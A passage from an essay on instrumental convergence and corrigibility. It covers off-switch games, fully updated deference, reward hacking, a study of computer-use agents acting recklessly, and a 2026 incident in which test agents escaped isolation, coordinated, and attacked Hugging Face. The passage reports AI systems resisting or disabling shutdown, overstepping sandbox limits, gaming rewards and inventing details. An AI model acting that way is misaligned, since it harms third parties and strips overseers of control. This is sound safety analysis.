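| Buy more steel | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Displace people | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

If it can't buy steel, displacing people is better than working with what it has only if

0.9(1 − p) > 0.6,

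which means that p must be less than one third. If it can buy steel, p must be less than about 22%. Buying steel, on the other hand, is better than not buying it whatever p is. The agent doesn't have to know what a paperclip is to know that it wants more steel. Ambiguity thus favours means that help on every reading, and it can count against means that some reading forbids.

Ambiguity about a goal restrains an agent most when the goal is easy and bounded, which is also when the agent has the least to gain from a takeover. An agent that needs only ten paperclips might have a 99% chance of success without displacing anyone and a 99.9% chance if it displaces people. Even a 1% probability that the clips must be usable is then enough to make displacement the worse plan. The same 1% would make almost no difference to an agent whose goal is to make as many clips as possible, because it would accept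 nearly any risk of ending up with none for a chance to make a trillion instead of a million.

These calculations assume the agent can compare scores across readings, so that 0.6 on one reading is worth as much as 0.6 on another. As in the choice between ordinary and tiny clips, a different scale can change the answer. If the agent treats success on the usability reading as ten times as important, it will displace people only if p is below about 5%, compared with one third before. If it treats that success as a tenth as important, it will displace them whenever p is below about 83%.

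An agent with incomplete preferences prefers one plan to another only if it is better on every reading of the goal. Such an agent would still rather buy steel than work with what it has. But displacing people is better than buying steel on some readings and worse on one, so the agent has no preference between them. On Bales and colleagues' view it may then choose either, so the ambiguity means the agent isn't required to displace people but still might.

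Should the agent settle the question before it acts? Suppose p is 20%, and it can find out for certain which reading is right. If the clips must be usable, it will buy steel and score 0.7. Otherwise it will displace people and score 0.9. Its expected score is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86,

compared with 0.72 if it displaces people without finding out. So it should be willing to give up as much as 0.14 to learn what its goal means before doing something that one reading forbids and that it can't undo. But if its only choice were whether to buy steel, it would have no reason to settle the question first, because the answer wouldn't change what it did.

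An agent also needs resources to work out what its goal means, since it has to stay switched on and more computing power may help it think. If it can never be completely sure of the answer, it could keep investigating for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips. As with recounting, further investigation is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does, and there may be no fact about staples to discover.

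An agent could also try to satisfy several readings of its goal at once. If it needs ten of something and doesn't know whether that means clips or staples, it can make ten of each, which takes more steel than making only one kind. Ambiguity can therefore make an agent more cautious about displacing people while also giving it a use for more resources.

### Could the agent just pick the easiest reading?

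Suppose an agent wants ten paperclips and there are already ten staples in the drawer. If it decided that staples count as paperclips, it would have nothing left to do. An agent that could interpret its goal this freely might never need power.

By the agent's present standards, though, this would usually be a poor choice. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that staples count, and a 95% chance that it would succeed in making ten ordinary clips, which count on either reading. Relying on the staples gives it a 30% chance of having what it wants, and declaring that they count wouldn't raise that chance. Making the clips gives it at least a 95% chance. This is the usual argument for goal-content integrity, applied to a reading of the goal instead of the whole goal.

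*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), challenges that argument. It separates means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to take a required means, and by the time it would fail, it no longer has the goal. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They think she does nothing irrational on either day.

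One critic replied with a slightly simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she keeps her goal.

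Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to achieve your goal, except when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because you will no longer have the goal when you fail to achieve it. The critic answers that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, regardless of whether you later count as having failed.

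The critic has the stronger argument if Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue, because that goal concerns the wall, which will be unpainted whatever she wants on the second day. The paper's conclusion is more plausible if her goal has a hidden condition, such as painting the wall for as long as she feels like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* also notes that what a person has reason to do can differ from what it would be rationally coherent for them to do. So even if Marian is never incoherent, she may have had a good reason to press the button.

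In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that instrumental rationality forbids giving the goal up. He doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals, and he allows that they might preserve them for other reasons. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to drift toward an easy reading of its goal.

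Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future. Let V₀ be its present utility function, Vₜ the one it will have at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could try to maximize either

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximizes the first sum judges every future moment by what it wants now, so it makes paperclips. One that maximizes the second judges each moment by what it will want then. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, it would want to change its goal at once to one that is very easy to achieve. It would decide that staples count as paperclips, or that anything does. No one would build such an agent for a factory, because it would never make a paperclip. It could still be harmful, because once it had an easy goal, it would have a reason to stop people from restoring the hard one.

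Even an agent that maximizes the first sum can change its goal when the change makes no difference to what it does. Another participant imagined a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. The machine first gathers materials and then makes clips. If it will have no opportunity to make more clips by killing someone, it loses nothing by dropping the ban on killing while it gathers materials. An agent with an ambiguous goal could likewise discard a cautious reading while that reading was irrelevant, and then lack it in a situation it hadn't foreseen. But the agent has no reason to drop the reading unless doing so saves it something, and a small chance that the reading will matter later is a reason to keep it.

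Even when there is no fact about whether staples count, the agent has a reason to make the clips. The easy reading, on which staples count, is most tempting in this case, because neither reading is a mistake and ten staples are neither better nor worse than ten clips. But the agent can leave the staples in the drawer and make the clips as well. This does at least as well as stopping at the staples on every reading, and better on the reading that excludes them. An agent has a reason to stop at the staples only if it minds the effort or wants the steel for something else.

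## Will an agent that is unsure of its goal ask people or go ahead?

An agent that is unsure which reading of its goal is right can benefit from finding out before it does something it can't undo. The person who set the goal is often the best source, so the agent might ask first and perhaps obey the answer. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has based a proposal for safe AI on a version of this idea.

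*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

A blog post on the proposal, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. This Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed goal treats her as an obstacle, but one that follows Russell's principles treats the barricade as evidence that she doesn't want the children to go, so it keeps them at home.

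Strictly speaking, the second robot's final goal is unambiguous, because it always wants whatever the mother wants. Like Bostrom's AI with the sealed envelope, it is uncertain about a fact, but here the fact is what the mother wants, which she reveals by what she does. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the human and the robot share one utility function but only the human knows what it is.

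### The off-switch game

Most robots with a goal have a reason to stay switched on because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about what people want would remove this reason.

Their robot is considering an act with a utility of U for the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also announce the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows whether U is positive.

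A rational human allows the act only if U is positive. If E stands for the average over the values that the robot thinks U might have, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the act if U is −8. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

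If the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting, for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its action should wait, though it gains only 0.08. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, so it is indifferent between waiting and acting.

That indifference turns into resistance if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever choice is right. In the first example, waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e, which is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 35%. The same calculation for other beliefs gives these limits:

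| Robot's belief about U | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Gain from waiting | Waiting pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −8 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% of the time |
| 30% chance of +10, 70% of −8 | −2.6 | 3 | 3 | 35% of the time |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −8 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% of the time |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never |

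In the second row, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, so the gain is 3 and not 5.6.

We don't always want a robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also consider a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which leaves the robot more reason to defer than a constant error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

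Designers who try to make a robot safe by making it extremely uncertain also make it less useful, because it will ignore good evidence about what its user wants. The more options the robot has, the more usefulness designers give up for the same willingness to wait.

### More rounds and private information

The game lasts one round, so the robot has no later rounds to stay on for. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends it to 100 rounds with two possible acts, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) In the first round, the robot proposes the bad act and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the act is bad, but the other act might be good, and there are 99 rounds left in which to do it.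 The robot therefore ignores the instruction and proposes the other act.

This is disobedient but fairly harmless, and a small change fixes it. If the human can answer "wait" as well as "switch off", a rational human who wants the robot to try something else will say "wait". An instruction to switch off then means that nothing else is worth trying, so the robot obeys.

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these utilities:

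| Human's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. So a robot may act without asking even when the human is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same goal.

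If the robot could tell the human everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make a robot that acts optimally defer less often. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves people, and a robot that bypasses the off switch isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own.

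### Uncertainty about paperclips

In all these versions, the robot waits because it can learn about its goal from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a switch that is triggered at random, for example by lightning. If the switch has a 50% chance of stopping the robot whatever U is, waiting in the first example is worth 1.4, half the value of acting at once (2.8), so the robot should act at once.

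An agent that is unsure what "paperclip" means, and doesn't care what people want, is in much the same position. Suppose it could turn its steel into staples, which would be worth +10 if staples count as paperclips and −8 if they don't, because it would have wasted the steel. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they count. Learning the right answer from someone who knows it would be worth 3.2 to the agent, just as in the off-switch game.

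But it has no reason to let that person decide whether the plan goes ahead. People would stop the machine because they had enough staples or disliked the noise, so being stopped would not help the agent learn whether staples count as paperclips. If they would stop it half the time whether or not staples count, giving them the decision is worth only 1.4. The agent therefore does best to ask its question and disable the off switch. Russell's robot has a reason to respect the human's veto as well as to ask, because the veto itself answers its question.

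An agent that consults people only for information also stops needing them once it can find the information elsewhere, perhaps in a dictionary or a folder of old emails. It might even trust the emails more, because people can have a reason to mislead it. In the earlier example, an agent would displace people only if paperclips didn't have to be usable, so anyone who knew this would tell it that paperclips had to be usable, whatever they really thought.

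A machine that asks many thoughtful questions about our wishes doesn't necessarily care about fulfilling them. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn our true utility function, because knowing it would help the agent pursue its own goal.

One reading of an ambiguous goal could be that the agent should do whatever its makers wanted. The agent would then give their veto some weight, but possibly not enough to obey it. Suppose a plan they oppose is worth +10 on every other reading and −8 on this one, and the agent gets 0 if it obeys the veto. If the agent gives this reading probability p, it obeys only if 8p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means p must be above about 56%. Russell's proposal avoids this problem by making what people want the agent's whole goal.

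### Mistakes that the robot doesn't suspect

A robot could care about what people want but be mistaken about how to work that out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the robot's reason to obey.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is right. There is a 10% chance that the robot's program contains a sign error that makes it value the risky act at either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still unsure which value is right, but both are higher than 1, so it will choose the risky act whatever the human tells it.

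There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky act is disastrous. This lowers the expected utility by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since the human can never get more than 2, the expected utility is negative whatever orders she gives. An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey that either.

If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe act and switch the robot off if it disobeys. Her utility is then 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so her expected utility is 0.9.

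The faulty robot should doubt the rule that assigns a value to each case, but it is only uncertain about which case it is in. The theorems about deference don't apply to this robot because they assume that it draws the right conclusions from its evidence. Carey argues that an off switch should work precisely when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a flawless account of everything the robot might need to doubt.

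He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly. But even a robot that must obey the shutdown switch may avoid any situation where someone could press it. A large reward for shutting down would make the robot switch itself off even when it was working properly. A reward equal to what it expected from continuing would make it indifferent, but then even a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, would make it avoid the switch.

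A robot can be hard to correct even when its programming has no errors. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape the human wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take the next block at the side or on top. The human puts a block at the side.

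The robot reasons that someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the other would do it half the time. If it gave the right shape a probability of b beforehand, this now rises to

2b/(1 + b).

If the robot starts out 30% confident in the right shape, its confidence rises only to about 46%, so it still builds the wrong one. If the human put the block on top, the robot would become more confident in the wrong shape, since that move suits only that shape. If the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move the human can make will stop it from building that shape.

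Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot treat the human's move as a deliberate signal. A human who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the human wants the first shape. They prove that this method resolves the uncertainty in one step for a certain class of games. The method wouldn't help Carey's faulty robot, which could understand every signal and still prefer the risky act.

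Some researchers would rather not make obedience depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats deference and keeping the off switch available as separate values that rank above the agent's task. The drawback is that obedience no longer follows from wanting good results for people. The paper proves that an agent can be fully correctable without benefiting people, or benefit people without being fully correctable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes another approach to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown. This might make deference a stable habit. With either approach, designers still have to make sure that the agent acquires the value they intended.

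### When the robot has nothing left to learn

If the robot waits only because people know something it doesn't, it has less reason to wait as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with others, argues that this reason eventually disappears. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The blog post on Russell's proposal describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This rules out blue paperclips, but the AI can't tell which of the other two is right. If it guesses, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of what it could. If people would achieve 70% by the AI's own standards after switching it off and taking over, then shutting down is better than guessing.

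But the AI could instead resist shutdown, find out which of the two things people want, and make only that, which could achieve 100%. An AI that expects to find the answer later therefore has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. In the first example, learning U for certain this way would be worth 6, the same as waiting for a perfectly rational human. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.08, so the robot would rather disable the switch and learn U itself.

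This matters little if the AI correctly learns what people want, since it will then do that. The danger is that it learns something else and people can no longer persuade it to change. In the blog post's darkest version, the AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people for the colour, and after they answer red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

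In comments that the post quotes, Russell objected that staying on to observe is itself an act that people might not want. The AI could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless it is certain that staying on is harmless, it should announce that plan too and let people veto it. This is a good reply to the calculation above, which assumed that disabling the switch did people no harm. If people want to stay in control, disabling the switch does them harm by the robot's own standards. But the reply works only while the AI believes that people might have a good reason to switch it off.

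Russell also thought the paperclip example was unfair. To become certain that people want coloured paperclips, an AI would have to start by giving every other possibility a probability of zero. Russell's machine starts out unsure which of many possible utility functions is right and changes its estimate gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if its final utility function were slightly wrong, he argued, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

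Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule anyone now knows how to state. If the rule were perfect, we would never need to switch the machine off, but the machine still wouldn't let us correct a mistake in the rule if there were one.

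Russell's figure of 99.9% measures an error by how much people lose from it, a loss that designers can't know in advance. A rule that was right about nearly everything, but missed that people want a say in their own lives, might look almost perfect and still produce a disaster. But Yudkowsky assumes, rather than proves, that every rule we could write would end up far from human values. According to the post, the two mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no one could correct. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model, so Russell's proposal needs a further safeguard against mistakes the robot doesn't suspect.

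*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues more optimistically that these robots often fail gently. When they ignore an instruction to switch off, they typically pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan that people rejected. This is reassuring if a robot wants to try another action or save people time, but less so if it is sure you love vanilla ice cream and takes your request for chocolate as a sign that you can't admit it.

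### When is a question worth asking?

Asking takes up people's time and delays the task, which the discussion so far has ignored. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would never do anything unwanted, but it would be nearly useless.

A robot whose goal is whatever its user wants should ask only if the expected improvement is greater than the loss from asking. In the first off-switch example, it should ask if that loss is below 3.2. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule at every turn of a conversation. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts as soon as no question is worth asking.

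The value of asking a question depends on how uncertain the agent is and how much is at stake. An agent that has no idea whether you prefer a blue or a green folder may have little reason to ask. An agent that is 99% sure you want your photographs deleted should probably ask first, because a mistake would be so harmful. When an errand is narrow and its meaning is obvious, such as bringing the only parcel in the next room, the agent has almost nothing to ask about.

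People's answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for an agent that must either accept or reject something and loses 1 point if it chooses wrongly. The agent should ask if its own chance of error is greater than the points it loses by asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If asking loses it 0.03 points, an agent with a 10% chance of error should ask when people answer wrongly 5% of the time, but not when they answer wrongly 8% of the time.

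Sometimes it is better for an agent to act first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant with this option. The assistant considers what the user might mean, simulates the answers and corrections it might receive, and asks only if that is better than acting now. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time and a correction takes two. If the assistant is 80% sure what the user means, acting first takes an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes of the user's time, compared with one minute for asking. This reasoning fails for acts that no one can reverse, such as displacing people or melting down the only sample.

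An agent may also be able to look for the answer itself. In Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, several agents share one busy person, and each can search old records, ask a question or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α (alpha) the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

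pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to about 21% after one failure and about 8% after three, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But a question that one agent could have answered itself may delay another agent that needs help, so no agent can tell from its own uncertainty alone whether it should ask. Their model assumes that searches and people always give correct answers, which makes both options look better than they are.

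The value of asking also changes during a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the main theories of when to seek information all predict this. For example, learning that staples don't count could save all of an agent's steel if the agent hasn't cut any yet, but might save none after the steel is cut.

When agents compete, even a short delay can put one at a disadvantage. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether agents that would each defer when alone still do so in a group. Suppose two rival countries each have an AI with the beliefs in the first off-switch example. Each would gain 3.2 by waiting for approval. But if waiting lets the other side get ahead, and that reduces the payoff by 4, the AI should act at once. If each expects the other to act without asking, both may go ahead, even though either would have waited alone.

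## What do today's AI agents do with narrow or unclear tasks?

An ideal assistant asks about an unclear task whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption. Real AI agents behave as they were trained to, and researchers disagree about what behavior that training produces. Some expect training on difficult tasks to produce agents that pursue a result past any obstacle, while others expect agents that do the job and stop. Evidence on this question comes from a 2025 experiment with agents that operate ordinary computers and from a break-in that hundreds of agents carried out in July 2026 while they were supposed to be taking a test.

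### What does training reward?

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that an AI has to pursue outcomes to do the hardest useful work, such as curing cancer or proving Fermat's Last Theorem. No one can write down the steps of such a project in advance, so people can describe it only by its result. Barnett and Gillen were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though they present the views as their own.

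They make the idea of an outcome goal precise. Let a stand for an agent's early actions, s for the state of the world some time later, and g for whether the agent has achieved its goal. The goal is about an outcome if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where I measures how much someone who already knows s would learn about g by finding out a, and ε (epsilon) is a small number. Anyone who can see that the cauldron is full doesn't need to know how the broom filled it. To tell whether an agent has kept a rule such as "never lie", on the other hand, you have to know what it did. Many assignments combine an outcome with rules, as chess does when it requires a player to reach checkmate by legal moves.

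Their main argument is that a hard project keeps running into unforeseen problems, and there are too many possible problems for training to supply a ready-made response to each. It takes less computation to learn a general method for working out which actions lead to the result. An AI that has already overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal will probably overcome the next similar one.

The AI may then treat its own rules as obstacles. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and punish it whenever they catch it stealing. It might learn to want honestly earned money. Or it might learn to want money and, separately, to reject plans that look like stealing. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but in the second case it could later get around its rule by hiring someone else to steal. Training might instead leave it with the false belief that cheating never works,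 which it would drop once it learned otherwise.

Barnett and Gillen also think that useful means can turn into final goals. If an AI is trained to run a factory, influence over the employees helps it succeed, so training also rewards gaining influence. The AI could end up valuing influence slightly for its own sake. This would have little effect in the factory, but it could have a large effect if the AI later had an easy way to gain far more influence. An agent with a narrow task would then have a reason to seek power even when power no longer helped with the task.

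Their argument doesn't cover every job, since they accept that AIs can do economically useful work, such as writing relatively simple code, and still be safe. They also don't claim that a capable agent will inevitably use any means necessary, because it may have learned rules it won't break.

Sceptics doubt that ordinary training leads to goals without limits. They argue that developers mostly set tasks that end, such as fixing a bug, and that an agent gains nothing by continuing to work or gather computing power once the task is done. To be learned, a goal that extended beyond the task would have to work better than simpler habits, despite any penalty for wasted computation. The sceptics add that current models, unlike the enchanted broom, stop once the work looks finished.

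People who doubt that an AI with a narrow task would seek power accept that a badly chosen reward could produce an open-ended goal. In a boat-racing video game, for example, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, because the points never ran out. Their opponents reply that some commercial aims, such as keeping users engaged, have no natural end either. These opponents also suspect that today's models stop partly because they lose track of long tasks, and expect people to request open-ended projects as soon as AI can carry them out.

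Both sides could be right about bounded tasks. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is a bounded goal, but Barnett and Gillen's argument relies only on its difficulty. The sceptics explain why an agent would stop after it succeeds, but not what it would do if it kept failing.

Thorstad has a different reason for doubt, which is that language models understand what people mean. Cruder systems exploited whatever their designers happened to reward. One was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. GPT-4o, by contrast, refused on moral grounds to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer. Thorstad also asked it about the game in which an agent had learned to hoard keys and ignore chests, and it rejected that strategy because only opened chests earned points. But an agent that cared only about its score would give the same answer, so this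 second refusal isn't evidence that GPT-4o cares what people meant.

The source of this understanding may matter. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) note that language models first learn to imitate human writing. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine such a model counting and recounting a pile of paperclips until it had consumed the world. But developers now add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer can check. A similar method taught AlphaZero to play board games with strategies that people found alien. Salib and Goldstein warn that this second stage could make models' methods less human.

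### Guessing what the user meant

In *Just Do It!?*, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators tested how agents handle flawed instructions (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine language models as computer-use agents, which look at a desktop computer's screen and operate its mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks that all called for some hesitation. In 30 of them, an innocent request became harmful in context, such as copying a text file into an online comment when the file contained a death threat. Another 30 were ambiguous or lacked necessary details, and the last 30 were contradictory or impossible.

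In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder, but the folder held two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name, ran it without reading it and deleted all the files. In other tasks, they invented email addresses and the amounts of money transfers. An agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability, because that reduced the tax.

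Another language model judged first whether the agent in each attempt intended to press on blindly, and then whether it carried out that intention. The table gives the results as percentages of the tasks.

| Model | Ambiguous tasks: pressed on | Ambiguous tasks: carried it out | All tasks: pressed on | All tasks: carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 57 | 84 | 54 |
| o4-mini | 77 | 60 | 87 | 58 |
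| GPT-5 | 87 | 50 | 86 | 46 |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60 | 40 | 73 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63 | 37 | 66 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57 | 47 | 63 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 57 | 96 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 20 | 84 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77 | 17 | 89 | 18 |
| Average | 74 | 43 | 81 | 41 |

The two smallest models, Qwen and Llama, did the least damage only because they were bad at using a computer. They showed as many reckless intentions as most of the larger models. The differences between models with similar scores mean little, since each ambiguous task accounts for more than three percentage points of a model's score.

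Ambiguity did little to restrain these agents. An agent that weighs several readings of its goal should find out which is right before doing anything it can't undo, and here it could have done so by opening two short files. The agents mostly acted on one reading without considering another. Shayegani and colleagues noticed that the agents tended to think about how to do a task rather than whether to do it, and sometimes justified a harmful step simply because the user had asked for it. Telling the models to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

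Agents came closer to the detours that instrumental convergence predicts when they were given the impossible tasks. When a user asked for 20,000 gigabytes of extra memory space on a disk that couldn't hold it, agents failed with the ordinary menus, so they tried more powerful system commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start. They didn't try to acquire anything outside the machine, though.

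These percentages don't measure how often agents behave like this in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced blind persistence. Agents could only use the mouse and keyboard or declare that they had finished or failed, so asking the user wasn't an obvious option. The judge also found blind persistence slightly too often. When people checked 48 attempts, all by GPT-4.1, they disagreed with about one in eleven of these findings. If the same share was wrong for every model, the corrected overall rate would be about 73% rather than 81%. The agents also had at most 15 steps, which left them little time for an elaborate detour.

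### A test with impossible questions

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents far more time when it ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got past the program's defences. The goal was narrow in almost every sense, since it was easy to describe and each agent needed only one flag from one program. The agents also had limited computation, although some could run for days.

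ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

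OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent decided its task was impossible. It found that it could leave notes for other agents on a shared internal system, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the system as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned one another work and gained access to the open internet. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its systems and downloaded four private code repositories before the company locked them out on 13 July.

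An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, powered most or all of the rest. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The 700 attackers were a small share of all the agents taking the test, but most agents never found the message board. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board quickly joined the attack.

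These agents acquired resources by any ordinary standard. They started with one program to examine and ended up with internet access, stolen credentials and control of other people's computers. Each agent's goal was limited to one flag, but that limit didn't stop them from acquiring resources. The difficulty of the task predicts their behaviour much better than the limit does. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

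The condition for a detour explains this pattern. An agent with an impossible task can't succeed by the permitted route, so it risks nothing it wants by trying a forbidden one. But agents with impossible tasks may simply have had more time to stumble on the board, because they kept running after agents with easy tasks had finished. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, which fits both explanations.

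### What were the agents looking for?

Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for something that would let them pass the test. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

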